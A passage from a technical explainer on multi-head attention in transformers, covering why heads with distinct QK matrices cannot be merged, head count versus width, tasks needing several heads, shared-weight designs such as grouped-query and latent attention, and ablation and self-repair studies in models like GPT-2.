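It follows that no single head can replace two working heads with different QK matrices, where "working" means that neither OV matrix is zero. Suppose a head with matrices QK_3 and OV_3 did equal their sum on all inputs. Subtracting it gives

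```
head 1  +  head 2  -  head 3  =  0      on every input
```

The left-hand side is a layer with OV matrices OV_1, OV_2 and −OV_3. If QK_3 differs from both other QK matrices, all three OV matrices are zero by the theorem, which contradicts the assumption. If QK_3 equals QK_1, heads 1 and 3 share a pattern and merge into one head with OV matrix OV_1 − OV_3. That leaves two heads with different QK matrices, so OV_2 must be zero, again a contradiction. The case where QK_3 equals QK_2 is the same.

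The argument holds for a third head of any width, because QK_3 and OV_3 can be any matrices of the right size. The same reasoning shows that H working heads with distinct QK matrices cannot be merged into fewer heads. The single head built from copies of the tokens is not a counterexample, because it takes a longer and wider input and uses a special mask.

Repeating a token shows why a merger that works on one text breaks on another. Keep the first token of the example and repeat the second token m times, reading the output at the last copy. Head 1 prefers the first token to any one copy by a factor of 9, so its weight on the first token is 9/(m + 9). For head 2 the factor is 1/4. Suppose the two heads had the same OV matrix, the case where averaging the patterns works on one text:

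```
copies of the second token                   1       3       9
head 1's weight on the first token         0.900   0.750   0.500
head 2's weight on the first token         0.200   0.077   0.027
average of the two                         0.550   0.413   0.264
single head that matches at one copy       0.550   0.289   0.120
```

A single head that fits the short text loses interest in the first token too quickly as the text gets longer.

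### Two ways to prove it

An identity that Kim and Kim use for recovering weights turns this table into a short proof. Take a text made of one token q + u followed by m copies of q, and read the output at the last token. Let r_h be the factor by which head h prefers q + u to q. Its weight on the first token is r_h/(m + r_h), so its output is q OV_h plus that fraction of u OV_h. A text containing only q gives the sum of the terms q OV_h. If the layer outputs zero on every text, subtracting the two outputs leaves

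```
sum over h of  r_h / (m + r_h) · u OV_h  =  0      for m = 1, 2, 3, ...
```

The left-hand side is a ratio of polynomials in m, so if it is zero for infinitely many values of m, it is zero for every m, including negative values. Distinct QK matrices give distinct factors for almost every choice of q and u. As m approaches −r_1, the terms for the other heads then stay finite, while the term for head 1 grows without limit unless u OV_1 is zero. So u OV_1 is zero for almost every u, which means that OV_1 is zero. The same argument applies to every other head. Tran, Vo and colleagues also start from texts with one repeated token, but they finish with a longer argument about determinants.

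Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove a more general version using exponential polynomials, which are sums of terms of the form "polynomial times e to the power of a polynomial". For two heads, let s_1(i) and s_2(j) be the scores that the heads give tokens i and j for some fixed query. Multiplying the layer's output by the denominators of both softmaxes gives

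```
sum over all i, j of  e^(s_1(i) + s_2(j)) · (x_i OV_1 + x_j OV_2)  =  0
```

The scores are polynomials in the entries of X. Exponentials of different polynomials with no constant term cannot cancel each other, whatever polynomials multiply them, so only terms with the same exponent can cancel. If both QK matrices are nonzero, the term for two different tokens i and j, neither of them the query, can share its exponent only with the term that has i and j exchanged, and only if the QK matrices are equal. Since they differ, x_i OV_1 + x_j OV_2 must be zero on its own for all vectors x_i and x_j, so both OV matrices are zero.

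### Rotary position encoding

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n becomes

```
x_m  W_Q R_(m-n) W_K^T  x_n^T
```

where R_(m−n) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. In effect, a head has a separate QK matrix for every distance. Two heads may therefore agree at some distances and differ at others, and where they agree, exchanging i and j can produce matching exponents. Tran, Bui and colleagues handle these coincidences by choosing tokens at several different distances and counting the permutations of heads that leave the exponent unchanged.

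The theorem requires all of these matrices to be nonzero and each pair of heads to differ at one or more distances. Under those conditions the heads are again independent. Two heads that treat neighbouring tokens identically but score tokens 50 places away differently can't be merged exactly.

The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding doesn't affect the earlier theorem. It adds a fixed vector to the token vector at each position, and if the token vectors can be any real vectors, the sums can be too. GPT-2's learned position vectors are also fixed once training ends, so the same argument applies to them.

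### The limits of the theorem

Both theorems concern exact equality. One head may approximate two very well, and the theorem gives no minimum error. It also doesn't rule out that a smaller layer matches a larger one on every text a model is likely to process, because it allows any real vectors as tokens, while an actual model produces only some of them.

Whether two heads can be merged also depends on the length of the text. Take one head with QK matrix M and another with −M, and give them the same OV matrix. On a two-token text, if one head has weights (0.9, 0.1), the other has (0.1, 0.9), and their weights on each token always add up to 1. A single head with a zero QK matrix and twice the OV matrix gives the same output, so the two heads can be merged for all texts of one or two tokens, even though their QK matrices differ. With three tokens, this merger fails. If the first head's scores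 are (ln 9, 0, 0), the two heads put a total weight of 0.818 + 0.053 = 0.871 on the first token, whereas the single head puts 2/3 on it, counting the doubled OV matrix.

Tran, Vo and colleagues note that their argument can fail at a fixed length, and they assume equality at every length. Kim and Kim prove that three tokens are enough. Their proof treats the strength of the change to the first token as a complex number, t. With two copies of the other token, a head's weight on the first token is e^(st)/(2 + e^(st)), where s depends on the QK matrix. The weight becomes infinite where e^(st) = −2. The real part of these points is ln 2 divided by s, so each value of s has its own set of points. With one copy, the condition is e^(st) = −1 and the real part is always 0, so the points for s and −s coincide, which is why M and −M caused a problem on two-token texts.

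The formulas in both papers by Tran and colleagues contain no causal mask. In the 2024 proof, the output comes from the first token, which in GPT-2 would attend only to itself. Kim and Kim read the output at the last token, which attends to the whole text with or without a mask, so their result covers a single layer of GPT-2 without biases. The proof for rotary encoding relies on tokens after the query, so it would need an additional argument to cover a left-to-right model such as Llama.

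All of these results are about one attention layer. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the question of whether a deep softmax-attention model's function determines its weights as an open problem. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) has since solved a simplified case, with one head per layer and no mask, residual stream or feed-forward layers. In that case, for almost all weights, the function determines each layer's QK matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the OV matrices.

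There are exceptions even there. If one layer has a zero QK matrix, it averages all the tokens and makes them identical, so the QK matrices of later layers have no effect on the output. A residual stream would prevent this particular collapse, because each token keeps its own vector. Konda also finds that the QK matrices of deeper layers are harder to detect from a softmax stack's derivatives at zero input. Detecting the QK matrix of a single layer requires derivatives of order 3, and detecting that of the fourth layer in a stack of four requires order 55.

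### What freedom remains

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists the weight changes that leave the output of multi-head attention the same. We can reorder the heads, change the basis of a head's queries and keys, or change the basis of its values. Tran, Vo and colleagues derive from the independence theorem that there are no others, as long as the QK matrices within each layer are distinct and every QK and OV matrix has the highest rank its head's width allows. Two such layers with the same function have the same QK and OV matrices, possibly in a different order.

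The conditions hold for almost all weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the exceptions lie in a set where certain nonzero polynomials in the weights vanish. Its example is the function abx, with weights a and b. Multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by it leaves the function the same, and if ab is not zero, every pair of weights that gives the same function can be reached this way. If ab is zero, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other. A head whose value matrix is zero and one whose output matrix is zero are related in the same way.

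In GPT-2 small, each head has 196,608 weights in its four matrices. The two changes of basis use two invertible 64 × 64 matrices with 8,192 entries in total, so 1/24 of the weights are redundant. A single head of width 768 would have as many weights as the whole layer, but half of them would be redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) connects this reduction in redundancy with the use of several heads, and estimates that in some configurations the function determines about 90% of the parameters. Rotary encoding leaves even less freedom, because a change of basis for queries and keys may only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates that the encoding rotates together. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

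These symmetries matter when comparing trained models. Tran, Bui and colleagues took six-layer models with four heads per layer and retrained only the first attention layer several times, starting from random weights each time. The model's error normally rises along a straight line between two sets of retrained weights. Reordering the heads to match left 62% to 91% of that rise, and also matching the bases inside the heads reduced it to between 7% and 12% of its original size. Much of the apparent difference between the retrained layers therefore came from the choice of basis.

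The researchers froze the rest of the network in that experiment, which strongly constrains what the retrained layer can do. When they retrained whole language models on large datasets, they found no reordering of heads that removed the rise in error. Either such models contain different heads, or the researchers missed the right alignment. Tran, Bui and colleagues point out that they cannot certify that an alignment is the best one.

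### Identifiable heads and meaningful heads

Determining a head from the layer's function is different from reading it off a single output. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that a later layer that receives only the sum cannot attribute its parts to particular heads. The parts are hard to label, but the information in them need not be lost. In GPT-2 the full output matrix W^O is square. If it is invertible, subtracting the output bias from the attention layer's output and multiplying the result by the inverse of W^O recovers each head's 64 numbers, but this requires knowing W^O.

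Recovering heads from the function is also very sensitive to error. Kim and Kim tested their method on layers with random weights that return a single number per text. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, it recovered every head in every test, including layers of eight heads in a stream of width 128. They then rounded the outputs to 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits. In a stream of width 3, the method recovered both heads to within 0.01 in 99 of 100 two-head layers, but it succeeded in only 1 of 100 layers with four heads and in none with eight. They prove that no single bound on the error holds for all layers with distinct QK matrices. A small error in the output can make heads with nearly equal QK matrices impossible to separate, even though they are distinct in theory.

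Tran, Vo and colleagues summarise their theorem by saying, roughly, that each head "plays its own unique role". This is true only in the sense that no combination of heads with other QK matrices reproduces a head's output on all inputs. The random layers in Kim and Kim's tests satisfy the theorem, although their heads have no learned function. We could also split a head that does one recognisable job into two, by dividing its OV matrix between them and changing one of the QK matrices very slightly. Under the theorem, these would count as two independent heads, although they still do one job. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated things would count as one.

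## Choosing the number of heads, their width and what they share

A layer's output is a sum over its heads however many it has, so the rewriting cannot explain why models use several. The number of weights depends only on the number of heads times their width, so one head of width 768 or 768 heads of width 1 would have as many weights as the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer. With that total width fixed, more heads give the layer more attention patterns, but each head compares tokens along fewer dimensions because the rank of its QK matrix is at most 768 divided by the number of heads.

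### Training with different numbers of heads

Vaswani and colleagues tested this trade-off on English-to-German translation in 2017. They held the computation constant and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

```
heads              1      4      8      16     32
width of each     512    128     64     32     16
BLEU             24.9   25.5   25.8   25.8   25.4
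```

In "Attention Is All You Need", the single wide head scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best settings, and 32 narrow heads scored 0.4 below. A separate test kept eight heads with values of width 64 but narrowed the queries and keys to 16, and the score fell from 25.8 to 25.1. The models had about 65 million parameters, and the paper reports one score per setting with no estimate of how much scores vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

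Having several patterns seems to matter more than learning all of them. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020), encoder layers with seven predefined patterns and one learned head translated almost as well as layers with eight learned heads. Layers with a single learned head and no predefined patterns were consistently slightly worse. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that some trained layers, but not all, can be reduced to one head without a significant loss.

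Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, kept the same number of heads but put them one after another. Their deep models have one head per layer, still of width 64, and divide each feed-forward layer into smaller ones, so the total size hardly changed. They tested a translation model and two sizes of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The BERT models were tested on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

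```
                        several heads per layer         one head per layer
translation, BLEU       6+6 layers, 8 heads    27.9     48+48 layers    28.4
BERT-base, MNLI (%)     12 layers, 12 heads    84.4     144 layers      85.6
BERT-large, MNLI (%)    24 layers, 16 heads    86.3     384 layers      87.7
```

Two of the three deep models failed to train until Liu and colleagues changed how they set the initial weights. The deep translation model also trained at about half the speed of the shallow one, which converged in fewer hours of computing, though in their introduction they report the opposite for a similar pair with six heads. They conclude that the main advantage of parallel heads is stable training.

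This experiment provides little evidence about merging heads into one larger head, because the deep models have as many heads as the shallow ones. The difference is that a head in a deep model can use the outputs of heads in earlier layers, while parallel heads all receive the same input.

### Tasks that one head cannot do at any width

Several results from 2026 show exactly what extra heads add. They use one attention layer whose input is a row of bits followed by a fixed query token. A linear readout of the layer's output at the query token must give the right answer. One simple task is the parity of two bits, where the readout should be positive if exactly one bit is 1.

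A single head cannot do this, however wide it is. Read along one direction, its output is a fraction N/D. The denominator D adds up the exponentiated scores of the tokens, and N adds up the same numbers multiplied by the tokens' values. Checking whether N/D exceeds a threshold t is the same as checking whether N − tD is positive. Every term in N and D depends on at most one bit, so g = N − tD satisfies

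```
g(0,0) + g(1,1)  =  g(0,1) + g(1,0)
```

Parity needs both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be, which is impossible.

Two heads are enough. Let w be the number of 1s, and give the tokens these exponentiated scores:

```
            query token    each 0    each 1    total
head 1          1/2          1/4       5/4      1 + w
head 2           1           1/2       3/2      2 + w
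```

If only the query token has a nonzero value, each head simply reports its attention weight on that token, p_1 or p_2. One linear readout then gives parity:

```
w       p_1       p_2       35 p_2 - 30 p_1 - 4
0      0.500     0.500            -1.50
1      0.250     0.333             0.17
2      0.167     0.250            -0.25
```

Both weights fall steadily as the number of 1s rises, so a threshold on either one can only separate inputs with few 1s from inputs with many. The readout must combine the two weights to get the parity, so anyone who studied the heads separately would find two rough counters and miss what the layer computes. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a different solution, in which one head essentially checks whether both bits are 1 and the other checks whether at least one is.

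*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. A linear readout recovered parity almost perfectly from the combined outputs of the heads, but could barely recover it from the output of any one head.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that computing the parity of k bits takes exactly k heads. Multiplying the readout by every head's denominator gives a sum of products with one factor per head. With k − 1 heads, each product depends on at most k − 1 bits, so it misses at least one. If we add up this sum over all inputs, with a minus sign wherever the number of 1s is odd, the total is zero, because flipping a product's missing bit reverses the sign and leaves the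 product unchanged. The total could not be zero if the layer computed parity, so k − 1 heads are too few. This lower bound holds for any head width and any numerical precision.

Viswanathan and colleagues extend the count to every function of n bits that depends only on the number of 1s. Such a function needs one head for each time its output changes as the number of 1s rises from 0 to n. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived this result and the other main theorems in about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean has verified them. Viswanathan and colleagues also show that 2^n − 1 heads are enough for any function of n bits. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n² heads or more.

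Real models usually have a feed-forward layer after the attention layer, which lets a single head do more. One head that attends equally to all the bits can pass on the number of 1s, from which a large enough feed-forward layer can compute the parity of a text of fixed length. But some tasks still require two heads. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) gives the example of checking whether all the 0s in a sequence come before all the 1s. Two heads can do this, essentially by finding the last 0 and the first 1, but one head cannot, even with a feed-forward network after it.

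With a feed-forward layer, a shortage of heads may also make a task expensive instead of impossible. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, study tasks that combine D separate extremes of a sequence, such as its largest and smallest numbers. With D heads, each can track one extreme. With s heads of width n, where s is less than D, the number of feed-forward parameters needed for an error of ε on a sequence of length T grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^k, where

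```
k  =  (T/4 - s - D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1)  -  1
```

With one head and 1,000 tokens, k falls from 61 at width 2 to about 2.8 at width 64, so width helps a great deal here. If the head is wide enough to give every token its own slot, it can pass the whole sequence to the feed-forward layer, which then does all the computation. The lower bound assumes a single layer and weights no larger than 1.

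Yu and colleagues also trained one-layer models to add up four different maxima. The error dropped sharply at four heads for all sequence lengths from 8 to 128, and they saw a similar pattern when they kept the total width at about 32. In a text retrieval task, longer inputs no longer reduced accuracy once the model had around 12 heads. That result is harder to interpret, because each extra head also widened the model by 32 dimensions and they measured accuracy on the training data.

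### Tasks that narrow heads do badly

Dividing a wide head into narrow ones restricts the attention patterns each head can produce. The logarithm of an attention pattern equals the scores before softmax plus one constant per row. Without a mask, the rank of the scores is at most the head width, so the rank of the logarithm is at most the width plus 1. The pattern itself can still have full rank, but a head of width 64 cannot produce every possible pattern on a text of 1,000 tokens.

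Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove a converse. If a head is at least as wide as the text is long, and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for every attention pattern of positive numbers, some choice of weights produces it. Those weights may depend on both the text and the pattern, whereas a trained head has to use the same weights for every text. Narrow heads are also less limited when each token attends to only a few others. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, cite an earlier proof that a rank of about the logarithm of the text length is enough in that case.

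Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained BERT-large, whose stream has width 1,024, with different numbers of heads. Most of the training used texts of 128 tokens, so with eight heads, each head is 128 wide, exactly the width the theorem requires. On the question-answering test SQuAD, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. The decline is small but in the predicted direction. When they fixed the head width at 128 in a stream of width 512, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the score from 89.6 to 90.95, though it also raised the number of parameters from 168 million to 319 million. This 32-head model still beat the standard 16-head BERT-large, which has 336 million parameters and a stream twice as wide.

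They also prove that a layer of narrow heads can't reproduce every layer of wider heads. In the proof's example, all the wide heads have the same QK matrix, so they share an attention pattern and merge into one head. In effect, the theorem shows that several narrow heads can't exactly replace a single head with a higher-rank QK matrix.

Amsel and colleagues show how large the approximation error can be. Their task is to return whichever of several points on a sphere in d dimensions is nearest to a query point on the same sphere. One head with a full-rank QK matrix can do this to any desired accuracy. Its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity, so the nearest point gets the highest score and almost all the weight. Its OV matrix then copies that point.

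For heads of rank r, they prove a lower bound using only two candidate points, at right angles to each other. To get the error below a threshold proportional to 1/(d + 1), a layer needs more heads than

```
C · 2^(d - (r + 1) log2(2d/r))
```

where C is a constant. In 64 dimensions, this is 2^50 times C for heads of rank 1 and 2^28 times C for heads of rank 8. At rank 32 the exponent is negative, so the formula no longer gives a useful bound. The proof allows the heads to have full-rank OV matrices and to compute their weights with any function of the r numbers they extract from each candidate point. It depends on the points being spread evenly in all directions, however, and text embeddings aren't.

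The penalty was larger in their experiments than the bound requires. One-layer models with full-rank heads accurately learned to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions, but those with 128 heads of rank 32 did not. Adding layers reduced the gap but did not close it. For two candidate points, they also construct a two-layer model in which many rank-1 heads vote on the answer. The number of heads it needs grows only as d³/ε², but it also needs extra input dimensions to label the points.

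### Storing many separate relations

Finding the nearest point applies one rule to all pairs of tokens. Many attention tasks instead depend on unrelated facts about which token goes with which. Adler (2025) studies this case in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* and finds that several narrow heads have an advantage even when each token has only one correct target.

Adler gives each of m items a random vector of width d and one partner that it should attend to. If m is larger than d, the vectors overlap, so storing one pair in a QK matrix slightly disturbs the scores for the others. Dividing the pairs among m/d heads reduces the interference in each head, because each stores fewer pairs. With Adler's construction, a single head needs a key width on the order of (m/d)² log m, while the separate heads need a total key width on the order of (m/d) log m. A different construction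 might let a single head use a smaller key width, since Adler does not prove a lower bound for all single-head designs.

In experiments with 64 to 512 items, the smallest total key width that worked grew roughly as m log m / d. The best heads were between 5 and 24 dimensions wide, with a median of 11. A single head often failed at every width Adler tried. Most of these experiments took the highest score across heads instead of using a softmax, but the advantage of multiple heads also appeared with softmax and in a full transformer layer using GPT-2's token embeddings. With less overlap between the vectors, a single head was competitive. In one test with 64 items in 32 dimensions, it sometimes beat 16 very narrow heads when the total width was small.

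Adler notes that if the scores of all heads are added, the heads reduce to a single head. This fits an experiment Adler cites, in which Zhong and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of the same width with different numbers of heads. Fewer heads improved a version without softmax but made the standard version worse.

### Heads that share weights

All of these comparisons assume that every head has its own four matrices. Many newer models share some of them. The layer is still a sum of the form

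```
output = sum over h of  softmax(X QK_h X^T) X OV_h
```

with the score scaling folded into QK_h and the mask left out. The designs differ in how they build the two matrices for each head:

```
                 QK_h                                OV_h
ordinary         W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T                     W_V^h W_O^h
grouped-query    W_Q^h (W_K^g)^T                     W_V^g W_O^h
latent           C_Q W_Q^h (C_KV W_K^h)^T            C_KV W_V^h W_O^h
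collaborative    W_Q diag(m_h) W_K^T                 W_V^h W_O^h
talking-heads    sum over k of                       sum over k of
                   P[k,h] W_Q^k (W_K^k)^T              R[h,k] W_V^k W_O^k
```

Grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups, and all heads in a group use the same keys and values. With four heads in two groups, the block-diagonal matrix of values becomes diag(V_1, V_1, V_2, V_2), where V_g contains the values for group g. Each head keeps its own queries, attention pattern and output matrix. Two heads in a group read the same 64 numbers from a token, but they can attend to it in different situations and write the result in different directions.

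Heads share keys and values mainly to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. GPT-2 small stores 1,536 numbers per token in each layer. Sharing within four groups of heads would reduce this to 512, and sharing across all heads, known as multi-query attention, would reduce it to 128. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), multi-query models were slightly worse than ordinary ones on most measures, but much better than models that saved memory by having fewer or narrower heads. This suggests that separate queries and outputs preserve much of the benefit of having several heads. Meta's Llama 3 shares within groups, which is called grouped-query attention.

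Multi-head latent attention compresses every token's vector before the heads use it. McCormick's *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* gives the sizes for DeepSeek-V3, a large open model with 128 heads per layer. The shared matrix C_KV reduces a token's 7,168 numbers to 512, from which every head computes its own keys and values of width 128. A second shared matrix, C_Q, reduces the same vector to 1,536 numbers for the queries. The queries and keys also have a separate part that carries the token's position, which the formulas leave out. Excluding that part, the model stores 512 numbers per token in each layer, whereas separate keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768.

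Each head still has its own pattern and its own small matrices, but the heads can no longer read from unrelated parts of the stream. Together they read 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions from a space of 512, so on average 32 heads read each dimension. McCormick suggests that this may make heads that detect the same feature more likely to represent it in the same way, but could also make some of them redundant. The heads' outputs are not restricted in this way. McCormick analysed DeepSeek-V3's output matrices and found that most layers used too many directions to fit into a shared space of 3,072 or even 4,096 dimensions without a noticeable error. Kimi K2, an open model released by Moonshot AI in July 2025, uses the same attention design with 64 heads.

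*Multi-Head Attention: Collaborate Instead of Concatenate* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020) replaces the fixed blocks with learned weights. All heads share one wide query matrix and one wide key matrix, and each head has a learned vector m_h that weights the shared dimensions when computing its scores. An ordinary layer is the special case in which m_h has ones in head h's block and zeros everywhere else. If every m_h were all ones, all heads would have the same attention pattern. Learned vectors let heads reuse each other's dimensions, which allowed the shared queries and keys to be made about four times narrower with similar accuracy. Each head still has its own mixing vector, attention pattern, and value and output matrices.

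*Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a layer that mixes heads both before and after the softmax. The learned table P combines the heads' scores before the softmax, and R combines the resulting patterns before they are applied to the values. Suppose the two heads from the earlier example keep their patterns of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), but the second head's values are weighted by the average of the two patterns, (0.55, 0.45). The output changes from (0.9, 1.6) to (0.9, 0.9). Head 2's pattern now contributes 0.8 to the second coordinate, and head 1's pattern contributes 0.1. Head 1's contribution is a cross term, which the block-diagonal form of an ordinary layer rules out.

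The second mixing step is linear, so we can apply it to the OV matrices instead of the patterns, as the table does. The layer is then a sum again, with one term for each softmax. But each term's QK and OV matrices combine weights from all the original heads, so only the attention pattern is still specific to one head.

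## Removing or changing one head in a trained model

The heads in a layer do not use each other's outputs, and the layer adds their outputs together. Removing one head can still affect the model's output differently depending on which other heads are present. Whether it does depends on how the rest of the model uses the sum.

Researchers assume this stronger independence whenever they switch off one head and treat the change in performance as the head's importance. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that an influential formal test of explanations makes the same assumption, and that it often fails in neural networks.

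### Two small calculations

Suppose two heads write (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the model divides their sum by its length, a simplified version of a transformer's normalisation. The sum is (3, 4), with length 5, so the next step receives (0.6, 0.8). Without head 2, the sum is (3, 0), with length 3, so the next step receives (1, 0). Head 1 writes the same vector both times, but its contribution after the division rises from 0.6 to 1.

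Now let the score for the correct next word be the sum of the two normalised coordinates. With both heads the score is 1.4, of which head 2 supplies 0.8. Removing head 2 lowers the score by only 0.4, because the normalisation then scales the remaining 0.6 up to 1.

A later step can also respond to the total in a way that hides a head's contribution. Let two heads each write 1, and compare a step that saturates at 1 with a step that responds only above 1:

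```
                            both     without   without   without
                            heads    head 1    head 2    either
total written                 2         1         1         0
saturating: min(total, 1)     1         1         1         0
threshold: max(total - 1, 0)  1         0         0         0
```

With the saturating step, removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. With the threshold step, removing either head alone lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. A feed-forward layer can compute either function. In both cases the heads' outputs add exactly, but the effects of removing each head alone do not add up to the effect of removing both.

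### How many heads a model can lose

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a model and measuring what changes. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* used the simplest version, setting a head's output to zero, on a translation model with 16 heads per layer and on BERT. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder changed the BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it.

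That doesn't mean the model could lose the other 88 together. In BERT, the researchers cut one layer at a time down to its best single head and left the other layers intact. None of the 12 cuts changed accuracy significantly, and the measured changes add up to a loss of about 3.3 percentage points. If the effects were independent, BERT with one head in every layer should lose roughly that much. But when the researchers removed heads from the whole network, starting with those they estimated to be least important, accuracy held up only until about 40% were gone and then dropped sharply. For the translation model, the limit was about 20%. Even cutting just one of that model's layers, the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, down to one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

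Training seems to produce the spare heads. In a smaller translation model, removing heads during the first two passes through the training data lowered the score in proportion to the number removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points when they closed the gates of 38 of its 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, a simpler task, keeping four encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

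The encoder's weights could change while the gates closed, so these figures don't measure the effect of removing heads from a fixed model. Some of the remaining heads took on new functions. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment shows that a translation model can manage with 10 encoder heads after retraining, but not that the other 38 did nothing before.

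*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a closer match between heads and features in a simplified model whose hidden features are known. If there are F features, greedy pruning can remove all but about F heads without much loss, at least for modified softmaxes that let a head lower its weights when it has nothing relevant to attend to. The researchers rescaled the output after each removal to keep its size constant, which removes one source of interaction between the heads.

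### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, shows how other heads can take over from missing ones. It measures performance on the "Mary and John" sentences by how far the model's score for the correct name, "Mary", exceeds its score for "John". The difference averages 3.56, and the correct name scores higher 99.3% of the time.

Three heads, called Name Mover Heads in the study, attend to the correct name from the end of the text and raise its score. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention weight on the correct name. When the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to a name's vector, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

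The researchers then knocked out all three. They replaced each head's output with its average on similar sentences with three unrelated names, rather than with zeros, so that later parts of the model still received any constant the head normally supplies. The difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to raise the correct name's score, and the researchers called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these resembled the original three, while the other four had been doing something else, such as copying both names equally.

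Heads in one layer don't receive each other's outputs, so the compensation has to come from later layers. Part of it comes from two heads that normally lower the score of the name the Name Movers promote. When the Name Movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery to them and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

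### What attribution and ablation measure

The Name Movers have a large direct effect and a small total effect. A head's direct effect is how much its output changes the score of the next word when everything else stays fixed, including the normalisation. Direct logit attribution measures this. The total effect is the change in the final score when we remove the head and let the rest of the model recompute. Ablation measures this, at least for the replacement we choose.

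Attribution can therefore show what a head contributes directly to the prediction, but not whether the model depends on it. A head that only supplies information to later heads may have no direct effect. Ablation can show what the otherwise intact model loses without the head, but a result near zero could reflect an idle head, a backup, or a later step that saturates.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced a middle layer's output, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers that normally reduce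 the top word's score reduced it less.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. But they ablated whole layers, so their 70% figure is weak evidence about single heads.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text and repeated the test across several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct next token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

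For many heads in later layers, the model compensated to some degree when the head was removed (self-repair), but the recovery was rarely complete on average. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

In some of the models nothing follows the last layer's heads except the final normalisation, and even those heads showed self-repair. If S and S' are the normalisation's scale before and after the ablation, then

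```
change in score  =  (S/S' - 1) · old score
                  +  (S/S') · change in direct effect
```

In the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), S is 5 and S' is 3. The first term is (5/3 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.93 and the second is −(5/3) × 0.8 = −1.33. They add up to −0.4, as before.

Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects. Across many layers, changes in the final normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. For one head, the normalisation scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They therefore suggest either avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

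Another part of the repair comes from individual neurons in later feed-forward layers. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. The drop is small because the neuron no longer subtracts, not because a redundant component does the head's job. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves "intentionally", but came to think that much of the repair might be a side effect of other mechanisms.

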